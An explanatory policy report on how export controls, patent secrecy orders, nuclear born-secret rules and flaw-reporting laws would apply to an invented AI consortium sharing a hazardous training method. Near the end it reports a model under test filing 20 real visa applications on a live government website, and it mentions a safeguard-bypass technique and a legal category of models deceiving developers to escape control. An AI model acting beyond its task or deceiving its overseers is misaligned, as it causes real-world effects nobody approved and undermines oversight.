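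The directive is weaker than its reputation suggests. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, and it allows other restrictions where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The loophole seems to cover export control statutes.

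### How a containment clause can backfire

A consortium can lose the fundamental research exclusion if its partners review papers for dangerous findings before publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets out the EAR rule that researchers must be free to publish "without restriction" to qualify. The rule allows a short delay to protect a patent, a sponsor's check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's proprietary information, and federal laboratories' internal reviews, but it does not list a partner review for dangerous findings. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* says its scientists also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team.

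Suppose the invented consortium amends its charter so that its governing body can hold back any dangerous paper for six months. Before the amendment, a US member that planned to publish everything could discuss unpublished results with all nine partners. Now its results may become subject to the EAR, and it has to check whether it needs a licence for each partner's country. Most technology needs no licence for most destinations, so for harmless results the clause may only add paperwork. But a method for breaking into control systems is much more likely to be on the control list.

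The exclusion returns once the restriction has expired. The member may therefore need a licence during the six months when it wants to share the method in confidence, but not once everyone is free to read it. This is reasonable if the government's aim is to check who receives dangerous secrets, but it also gives the member an incentive to abandon containment and publish.

Lawyers for the consortium could argue that its clause is harmless because the EAR's definition of fundamental research mentions only restrictions accepted "for proprietary or national security reasons", and protecting water supplies might be neither. I doubt they would win easily, because the requirement of freedom to publish has no such qualification. It would be safer to submit papers voluntarily to the US government for review, since research released in line with such a review still counts as intended for publication.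 But members in Paris or Beijing may not want US officials to read their papers first.

### A professor's conviction

John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, believed that export controls did not cover his work. Boyce Martin (2011) recounts in the appeal court's opinion, *United States v. Roth*, that a company in which Roth held a minority share won an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for steering small military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant and signed a subcontract acknowledging export controls. The contract also barred foreign nationals from taking part.

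Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, one American and one Chinese. The company first tried to separate their work, but the Chinese student, Xin Dai, eventually got access to the weekly reports. Roth then wanted an Iranian student to replace Dai. The university's export control officer told Roth that the data were controlled and warned him not to take any abroad. In May 2006 he flew to China to lecture, taking a printed report, a flash drive and a laptop. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but he had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account. Scientific American's *Tennessee physicist sentenced to 4 years for sharing drone plans* reports that a jury convicted him on all 17 counts and that he received a four-year sentence.

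On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not yet military because the next tests would use a commercial aircraft. The court held that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. It also ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List.

Roth had signed the contract and ignored a direct warning, so his conviction is poor evidence that an innocent scientist risks prison for a careless conversation. The judge told the jury that a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful would be a defence. The more important point for a consortium is that one military project can bring early-stage data under ITAR, including data that look like ordinary engineering.

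### The attempt to control encryption

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked in 1992 whether he could publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code was speech and that the government could not require permission to publish it.

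A district court agreed with him in 1996. The government moved most encryption from ITAR to the EAR that winter, but the court reached the same result under the new rules. In May 1999 an appeal panel upheld that ruling two to one. The full appeal court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. Before it could do so, the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

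Bernstein's lawsuit was only one reason for the retreat. US companies also wanted to sell secure software abroad, where foreign competitors already offered strong encryption, but the version they could export easily was too weak. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser. The controls also produced absurd results, such as the State Department's 1994 decision to allow the export of a book containing printed encryption code but not of a disk with the same code.

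Even after the relaxation, the EAR did not treat encryption software like other public software. The 2001 text in COGR's handout expressly leaves it out of the general exclusion for published material. The episode therefore gives AI developers limited legal protection, and is better evidence that controls fail when the knowledge is already abroad and millions of ordinary customers want the product. Neither condition applied to the finder's method on the day it was discovered.

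### US rules for AI

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a general rule for AI, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless the weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

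On 12 June 2026 the department instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on an exporter immediately and without public consultation. The letter required a licence to give any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that this included the company's own foreign employees, and that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

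Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. It objected that the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders judge it. On 26 June the department allowed some "trusted partners" to use Mythos, as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models.

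Nobody tested the letter in court. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds the department cited, one of them a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay raises more doubt, because using a model may not "release" the technology inside it. A consortium still has to plan for such letters, because one could cut off its foreign staff the evening it arrives, long before a 30-day deadline for sharing.

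### EU law and China's draft

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers sending listed technology outside the EU electronically, including describing it over the telephone. It has no general rule on deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer in a French laboratory can usually be told whatever French colleagues are told, except for help with certain weapons and military uses. The EU's control list, updated in 2025, has no separate entry for AI models.

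The EU regulation excludes public information and basic scientific research. Its definition of basic research depends on whether scientists are seeking new knowledge of fundamental principles, not on whether they intend to publish. A containment clause therefore doesn't by itself remove the exclusion for basic research. But the exclusion would not help the finder much, because a method for breaking into water utilities has a very practical aim.

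China's proposed rules deal with AI much more directly. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 15 November. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect.

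According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter threshold and is closed, so its core technology would be restricted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but its weights are already public, and the draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

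This exemption is narrower than the American one in that it covers only what is already public, not what researchers intend to publish. However, China's commerce ministry promises automatic licences, approved almost immediately, for releasing AI technology as open source and for joint research that uses resources abroad. Customers overseas could also use a restricted model through a website or programming interface without an export licence, since the technology stays in China.

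The ministry lists AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code as prohibited technologies, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws as a restricted one. The category could determine whether Chinese researchers who make a discovery can share their method at all.

### Which transfers need a licence

Suppose the invented consortium has four American members, four European and two Chinese. Its charter requires each member to send the others its methods within 30 days but forbids publication. Suppose also that US and EU officials classify the finder's method as technology for developing "intrusion software", which both control lists cover. This classification is plausible but not certain, since the lists were not written for training recipes.

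| Finder | Recipient | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| American | European | Usually none beyond a standing US licence exception |
| American | Chinese | US licence |
| European | American | None beyond a general EU authorisation |
| European | Another EU country | Usually none |
| European | Chinese | Licence from the finder's national government |
| Chinese | American or European | Under the draft, impossible if the method is prohibited; a licence, perhaps automatic, if it is restricted |

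US export controls still apply to a technology after it leaves the country. An American member that discovers a method therefore cannot avoid the second row by sending it through Paris, because the French member would need US permission to pass it on to Beijing. The American member must also check the nationality of its own staff before sharing the method internally.

The US and EU lists exempt information about a flaw when it is sent to those responsible for repairing it. The finder would therefore not need a licence to warn a foreign manufacturer of water-control equipment, even if the warning had to include technical details. This warning is the disclosure most useful for defence. The charter requires the finder to send the recipe to nine AI laboratories. The exemption would not cover this because they have nothing to repair, so export law would restrict it.

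A licence may also come too late. US rules allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, while the charter gives the finder 30 days. A finder that is refused can appeal but cannot send the method in the meantime. EU governments tell one another about refusals, and a member state must consult the one that refused before licensing an essentially identical transfer. A European finder would therefore gain little by asking a subsidiary in another member state to apply.

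If a government refuses a licence, the finder must break either the law or the charter, unless the charter contains an exception like the one in ITER's agreement. An exception protects the finder but makes the exchange unequal. If each of the ten members makes one such discovery a year, and the US and EU governments refuse every licence for China while all other transfers go ahead, each American or European member receives nine methods a year and each Chinese member receives one. The Chinese members would then have good reason to stop sharing their own methods, and their government could refuse to license those transfers.

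Moving the consortium to a neutral country would not solve this. The AI company Manus developed its technology in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed to sell itself to Meta that December. 荣 reports that Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus was independent again by August. The regulators used investment law rather than export controls.

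## How do secrecy laws make inventors report a discovery and then forbid them to publish it?

A secrecy order can stop an American inventor from describing an invention to other Americans as well as foreigners, while export controls mainly restrict what the inventor may tell foreigners. The government usually learns of the invention from the inventor's patent application. A patent normally rewards an inventor for publishing, but if publication would endanger national security, the US patent office must withhold the patent and order secrecy. A separate US law on nuclear energy requires inventors to file a report even if they do not want a patent.

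### One application under the 1951 Act

Suppose the finder in the invented consortium is a US company that applies for a patent on its training method on day 10. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 does not require the company to apply, but the patent office screens every application it receives. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, part of the office's manual, includes provisional applications in this screening. These are early filings that reserve a filing date, so even a rough draft can start the process.

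The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out two steps for an invention in which the government has no property interest. If the commissioner of patents thinks publication "might" harm national security, defence agencies may inspect the application. If any of them decides that publication "would" harm it, the commissioner must order secrecy. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgment, which leaves a record of who could have leaked it. If the agency shows that even examining the application might be dangerous, the patent office seals it.

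The mildest secrecy orders only prohibit export and still allow disclosure for legitimate business purposes, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy. The strictest classify the application and forbid all disclosure. One standard form bars the inventor from telling anyone who did not know of the invention before the date of the order, including the company's own employees. It also covers unpublished details, so it would probably apply to the altered model as well as the recipe.

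Whether the order contains the method could depend on when it arrives. If it arrives on day 20, the finder cannot send the method to its nine partners by day 30, as the charter requires. If it arrives on day 90, and the finder needed no export licence, all nine partners will already have the method. The order would still stop the finder from telling anyone else, but a US court could do little if a partner in Beijing chose to publish.

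An inventor also needs a foreign filing licence to apply for a patent abroad within six months of the US application. Under the U.S. Code, this rule covers any invention made in the United States, and an applicant who ignores it can lose their US patent rights. Once a secrecy order is in force, the agencies that requested it must agree to any foreign filing. According to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025), the office will not forward a secret international application to the International Bureau, which administers such applications for many countries at once.

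According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, anyone who knows of the order and wilfully breaks it faces up to a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. The office can also declare the invention abandoned, and the owner then forfeits all claims against the government based on the invention.

A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the patent office must renew it whenever the agency decides the national interest still requires secrecy. The law sets no limit on renewals. An order in force during a presidentially declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Because of the emergency President Truman declared in 1950, orders needed no yearly renewal until 1979.

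An inventor can appeal a secrecy order to the secretary of commerce. In the video *Your patent sucks*, patent lawyer Hansen (2026) warns that an inventor can't go to court to have the order lifted. A constitutional challenge might be possible, because an order on a private inventor is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. But the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no inventor who had brought one. Public protest has sometimes worked. In 1978 the patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep a cipher device secret. It withdrew the order within months, after his university objected.

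### Claiming compensation

The inventor can claim compensation for damage the secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The right to claim for damage begins when the patent office tells the applicant that it would grant the patent if not for the order. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, if the agency puts the damage at $4 million and the inventor puts it at $10 million, the agency could pay $3 million and the inventor could sue for the other $7 million.

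A company under a secrecy order would have trouble proving how much it had lost, because it may not show its invention to customers or investors and so has few offers to produce as evidence. According to Sierra IP Law, the court in *Constant v. United States* accepted in 1980 that lost financing and lost licences could justify a claim, but after the trial the inventor got nothing because his evidence of damage was speculative. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over a secrecy order in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

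### How many orders are in force

At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and the Navy alone asked for 168. In February 2026, Hansen put the total at 6,543.

Secrecy orders on private inventors working without government support, known as "John Doe" orders, are unusual, because most restricted inventions have some connection with the government. The patent office imposed none in fiscal 2024, and Hansen counts 18 for fiscal 2025.

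The office lifted 40 orders in 2024. At that pace it would need about 160 years to clear the current list, so the yearly review seems to favour renewal heavily. Some orders end quickly. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) covers formerly secret patents and reports that the average order lasted 4.1 years and the most common length was one year. But the study could include only orders that the office had already lifted.

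### Restricted Data and the duty to report

The Atomic Energy Act can make information secret without an order. Its category of Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information in this category is classified from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this "born secret". Under Euratom, by contrast, information receives a security grading only when a government or the Commission asks for one.

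The Act also requires inventors to disclose to the government any invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy. Under Section 151, which WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities* reproduces, they must send a complete description within 180 days of discovering, or having reason to believe, that the invention has such a use. They can instead file a patent application within the same period. Officials must normally keep the report confidential.

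Suppose an engineer working alone realises on 1 January that she has found a cheaper way to enrich uranium. She must report it to the government by 30 June, whether or not she wants a patent. The method may be Restricted Data from the first day, so she could commit a crime by describing it to anyone else, even a colleague.

Section 151 also forbids patents on inventions useful only in nuclear weapons. An inventor who cannot earn a royalty may apply to the government for an award, but only after reporting the invention as required. The award gives an honest inventor some reason to report, but less to someone who expects to earn more by selling the method secretly. The government may never learn what that person leaves out.

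### The magazine that printed the hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy argued that the article contained Restricted Data, regardless of his sources, and asked a federal court to stop publication. In March, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction.

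Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let a reader build one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because it concerned historical material and no statute had expressly authorised an injunction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorised one here. He also weighed the serious restriction on the press if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it.

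The injunction kept Morland's article out of print for six months. It also drew attention to the subject and suggested that the article was at least roughly correct, since the government was unlikely to sue otherwise. In September a small newspaper in Madison published a letter from a computer programmer containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine printed the article in November.

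The appeal court therefore never decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own conclusions secret, particularly when they come from public material. It also left open how much danger the government must prove before a court may stop publication. Judge Warren accepted the government's argument, but his ruling doesn't bind other courts. An AI company that wanted to publish a hazardous method could easily argue that its case is different, because no statute makes AI research born secret.

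### Britain, Japan and inventors in several countries

Britain's Patents Act of 1977 resembles the US law but also lets officials restrict an application because publication might endanger public safety, even if it would not harm national security. The finder's method could meet either test. A government minister must reconsider the restriction within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that.

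Under Japan's system, in force since May 2024, the patent office refers applications in 25 listed technical fields to the Cabinet Office for a security review. Before the government restricts an invention, it must warn the applicant, who may then withdraw the application. An applicant who does not withdraw may not disclose the invention and needs permission even to use it, but can claim compensation for ordinary losses. The option to withdraw makes applying less risky, but it also means that an inventor can tell the government about a dangerous method and then withdraw without being bound to secrecy.

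Allied governments can protect the secrecy of patent applications filed by each other's inventors. The Federation of American Scientists lists US agreements to do this with 15 countries, including Britain and Japan, in addition to the NATO agreement. Under NATO's 1960 agreement, members keep a defence invention secret if another member has already imposed secrecy on it. An American company may therefore be able to file a patent application in London for a secret invention without making it public there.

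Without this sort of coordination, an inventor may have to break one country's rules to keep rights in another. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) recounts that in the 1940s National Cash Register, a US company, risked losing its British patent rights unless it pursued an application there, which a US secrecy order forbade.

An invention made jointly in Boston and Beijing would be harder to handle. The United States requires a licence before the inventors file in China, and China requires its own secrecy review before they file in the United States. Each review requires a description of the invention, so one government would have to let the inventors describe it to the other. The Federation of American Scientists' list of countries with a US agreement does not include China. The order's wording would not help much either, since the engineer in Beijing would already know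 the method.

### What wartime secrecy cost

The US patent office used secrecy orders most heavily during the Second World War, when it imposed them on more than 11,000 applications, about one in 25 of those filed. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed applications could trigger an order, but all four normally had to agree before the office lifted it. On 30 November 1945, after the war had ended, the office lifted almost all the remaining orders at once.

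Gross used this sudden change to measure the effects. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications from archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He first compared how patenting changed from before to after the war among companies that had different shares of their wartime applications restricted by the patent office. Companies with a larger share restricted became less likely to patent in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without contracts from the government's wartime research office.

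This does not prove that the companies invented less, because some may have switched to trade secrets. Gross thinks a fall in research is more likely, because large companies should have found it easier to switch, yet small ones reacted more. A separate test suggests that secrecy also delayed sales. About 10% of the new chemical terms in patents that the office had not considered for secrecy appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

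Gross measured follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 might for only a few months. He compared both with non-secret patents from the same field and year. Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the lost citations were from inventions made three or four years after the secret patent was filed, which suggests that secrecy delayed research rather than ending it.

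Gross found no such loss for companies with wartime research contracts. They could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may explain the difference. If so, allowing a trusted group to use a restricted discovery could preserve some of its value. But these companies also had a government customer and research money, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharing.

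Gross tested whether secrecy had worked by tracking words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Before 1945, words from secret patents became no more common than words from other patents, either in the text of non-secret patents or in a large collection of books. From 1945 they became much more common in both. This is good evidence that the ideas mostly stayed out of public view.

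The study is weaker evidence that the inventions stayed out of enemy or Soviet hands, because spies do not publish what they steal. It also leaves out patents from the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb programme on which Fuchs spied. The government was censoring and classifying other wartime information too, so the patent orders were not solely responsible for keeping the inventions secret.

### Measuring secrecy in peacetime

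De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied orders under the 1951 Act. Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so they looked at the earlier patents that its application cited. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, fewer people should build on those earlier patents too.

One study matched 505 patents cited by inventions under secrecy orders with 1,244 similar patents cited by inventions that had not been secret. Patents in both groups had received an average of 2.81 citations before the order. During the years of secrecy, those in the first group received an average of 2.33 more and those in the second 3.72 more. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated reduction in citations was about 40%. The reduction was slightly larger when the count continued for five years after the secret invention became public, so the lost research did not quickly reappear. A different statistical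 method gives a reduction of 29% during the secrecy period, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The study considered only orders lasting more than three years, since a patent normally took about two years to appear anyway. As a check, it repeated the analysis for orders of less than a year and found no significant effect. The effect of the longer orders was small and uncertain for inventors within 500 kilometres of the earlier patent's owner, but clear for those farther away. Nearby inventors may have learned what they needed through other channels. This is worrying for a secrecy law because it could mean that knowledge leaked locally, although neighbours may have had the same ideas independently.

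The comparison cannot rule out every difference between secret inventions and their matches. It also omits any follow-on inventions that companies kept as trade secrets, though patents by companies outside the defence industry fell as well. De Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that the Act achieves its aim of making sensitive technology less visible. That is plausible, but a fall in citations shows only that fewer people openly built on the work. A foreign laboratory could have been using it privately.

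A secrecy order on a hazardous discovery is meant to prevent some follow-on inventions. If the government had restricted the finder's method, the order would have succeeded where it prevented improved attacks, but any defences it also prevented would have been a loss. Neither study can separate these effects, because citation counts don't distinguish better weapons from better safeguards.

### AI methods that nobody patents

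Like Euratom's reporting duty, the 1951 Act depends on a patent application, so it does not cover a training recipe that an AI company keeps as a trade secret or posts online without seeking a patent. The British and Japanese systems have the same gap.

Secrecy orders can widen the gap. Suppose a method would be worth $10 million with a patent, $7 million as a trade secret, and $2 million under a secrecy order. On average, the company does better by applying for a patent if the chance of an order is below 37.5%. The peacetime chance is far lower. Gross counts 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. But at the height of the Second World War, the patent office restricted more than half the applications in the most sensitive fields, where the same company would have done better to keep its method a trade secret. In August 1945, US officials worried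 that a peacetime secrecy law would lead inventors to hide their work.

AI developers have stronger reasons not to apply for patents. A patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, and *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) describes patent filings as the world's largest open-source intelligence database. A training method may also lose its commercial value within months as rivals catch up. If a trade secret is worth more than a patent, the company will not apply even if it does not fear a secrecy order.

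The nuclear reporting duty has no such gap, because it begins with the discovery. A similar law for AI could require the finder to describe its method to the government within a fixed time. That period would have to be much shorter than 180 days, or the charter's deadline for sharing would pass first. The law would also need a workable definition of what must be reported. An engineer can usually tell that a machine enriches uranium, but may not know that a training method produces a dangerous skill until somebody tests the model.

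Treating such methods as born secret would be even riskier. A discoverer's staff could break the law by discussing an odd test result before they understood it, and the water utilities would have no right to learn how the attack works. The government would also have to enforce the rule against anyone who found the method on a home computer, including people who had never heard of the law.

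## Does reporting dangerous findings to a government keep them contained?

A law that made the finder describe a dangerous method to the government would contain the method only if officials guarded the description and did not use it themselves. Governments have tried compulsory reporting most with software flaws. China and the European Union both require companies to report certain flaws even if they have not repaired them yet, and the Chinese rules have been in force for five years.

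### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The report must identify the affected versions and describe the flaw's technical characteristics. Outside researchers may report to the ministry but do not have to. The rules forbid anyone to publish a flaw before the company has a repair, unless the authorities agree, or to describe an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. They therefore contain knowledge of flaws quite strictly, but give it to the Chinese state. Few companies can repair a serious flaw in two days, so the ministry usually learns of it while it can still be used in an attack.

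The ministry showed early on that it expected companies to report flaws quickly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free program that much of the internet used for keeping logs, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the program. The ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later and suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months.

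Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 found that state-backed hackers in China were using more zero-days, and said this "likely" reflected the first full year of the rules. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council think tank, found that the ministry passes the reports it receives to the national computer emergency team. The team's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

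Cary and Del Rosso showed that intelligence officers could see the reports, but not that hackers used them. Nobody has publicly traced a flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft's evidence for this link is even weaker. One of its examples, a flaw in SolarWinds file-transfer software, was already under attack in July 2021, before the rules took effect. Another came to light at a Chinese hacking contest, and flaws can reach the state that way without the reporting rules. Hackers can also find flaws on their own, and defenders may have become better at noticing them.

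Older evidence makes the suspicion more reasonable. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that the Ministry of State Security's public database usually listed flaws sooner than the American one, but was slow to list some that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The database's operators later changed the publication dates of at least 267 entries, which hid the delays.

Suspicion of a leak has been enough to make a company share less. In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether information had leaked to Chinese hackers from the programme it uses to warn security firms about flaws before releasing fixes. It then stopped sending sample attack code to firms in countries that make them report flaws to the government, and now sends them a written description instead when the fix is released. A Chinese member of the invented consortium could expect similar treatment even if it had kept everything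 confidential, because its partners would have to assume that its government might read whatever they sent.

### Europe's 24-hour notice

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower and requires manufacturers to report a flaw in a product only if somebody is actively exploiting it. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Each notice goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then normally passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. At least one attacker already knows about any flaw reported under this rule, so a leak would reveal less than it would in China.

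In October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to a draft of these rules in an open letter. They warned that dozens of agencies would hold a constantly updated list of unfixed flaws, which hackers would want to steal and governments might use for spying. They asked for an explicit ban on using the flaws for intelligence, and for companies to report flaws only after they had a fix.

The danger of such a list depends on how many unrepaired flaws it holds, which is the number of reports a month multiplied by the months each flaw takes to repair. Suppose companies send 50 reports a month and take two months to repair each flaw, so the list holds 100 unrepaired flaws. If each is worth $200,000 to a hacker and a break-in costs $5 million, breaking into one company for three flaws would lose money, but the list is worth $20 million. Stealing it stops being profitable only when companies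 repair flaws in about two weeks. Reporting flaws only after repair would keep the list almost empty, but officials could not warn anyone attacked before then.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but limited the information that circulates. Notices need only describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and the manufacturer can state how sensitive the information is. A national team may delay passing on a notice for as long as cybersecurity strictly requires. In exceptional cases, such as when wider circulation would create an imminent high risk, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at first learns little more than that a notice exists and which product it concerns. The reporting articles don't include the ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted. After less than three months, it is too early to judge whether the safeguards work.

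Hackers have broken into stores of this kind. In 2015 Mozilla discovered that an intruder had used a stolen password to read 185 confidential entries in its database of Firefox flaws. Of these, 53 described severe flaws, 43 of which Mozilla had already fixed. The intruder appears to have used one of the remaining ten to attack Firefox users. In January 2024 hackers entered a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still kept security assessments that chemical plants had been required to submit. The law behind this requirement had expired six months earlier. CISA found no sign that the hackers had copied anything.

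Reports about AI methods would be more dangerous to keep for a long time than reports about software flaws. A flaw report loses most of its value once users install the fix, but a reported AI method would keep working on every copy of the models that people had already downloaded. If companies reported ten such methods a month and none became harmless, the government would hold 600 after five years.

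### What AI developers must report

The main AI reporting laws mostly concern things that have already gone wrong.

| | What triggers a report | Who receives it, and when | Does it reach a breakthrough that has caused no incident? | What may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as passed in 2025 | A critical safety incident; regular assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; risk summaries normally every three months | Only if it affects one of those assessments | Trade secrets and security details, from published documents |
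| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety incident | An office in the state's financial regulator, within 72 hours | Generally no | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident; the release of a model that poses systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days of an incident and by the release date for a model | Partly, through the report on the model | Sensitive details, from public summaries; the AI Office gets the full report |
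| US federal requirement of October 2026 | "Incidents" involving a company's models | The government and those affected, "immediately" | No | Not specified |

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and outside a test meant to provoke such deception. The finder's discovery fits none of these, because an engineer deliberately trained the model and nobody got hurt.

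The risk summaries might not include it either. They cover a large developer's use of its own frontier models, a term the law limits to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An ordinary model that anyone can download may well fall below that threshold. The finder could then lawfully keep quiet, though the law protects employees who work on safety if they tell the authorities that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

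In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials the means to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach depends on officials getting enough detail, and Singer and colleagues write that California still has to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

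The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to covering a discovery itself. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must describe the model's dangerous capabilities and the tests that revealed them, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The signatory must update the report if new evidence seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A cheap method of teaching models a new skill for attacking water utilities could count as such evidence if it worked on the finder's own model. However, a finder with no model on the European market would have no report to update.

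Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US law requires developers to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but this duty also applies only once an incident has occurred.

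### A federal duty without a statute

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model had been told to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just set up to deal with advanced AI, responded that notifying the government of incidents is "not optional", according to the statement reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

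The statement cites no statute and sets no penalties. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which is probably the accord that six companies signed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The task force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

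Official documents support the same reading. A week after the statement, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose ten practices, all described as voluntary, include notifying the government. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary framework for testing models and specifies that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. A company that ignored the October statement would therefore probably break no federal reporting law, but it would still be taking a risk. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead customers about safety, helps to lead the task force, and the export letter to Anthropic in June showed how quickly the government can act against a developer.

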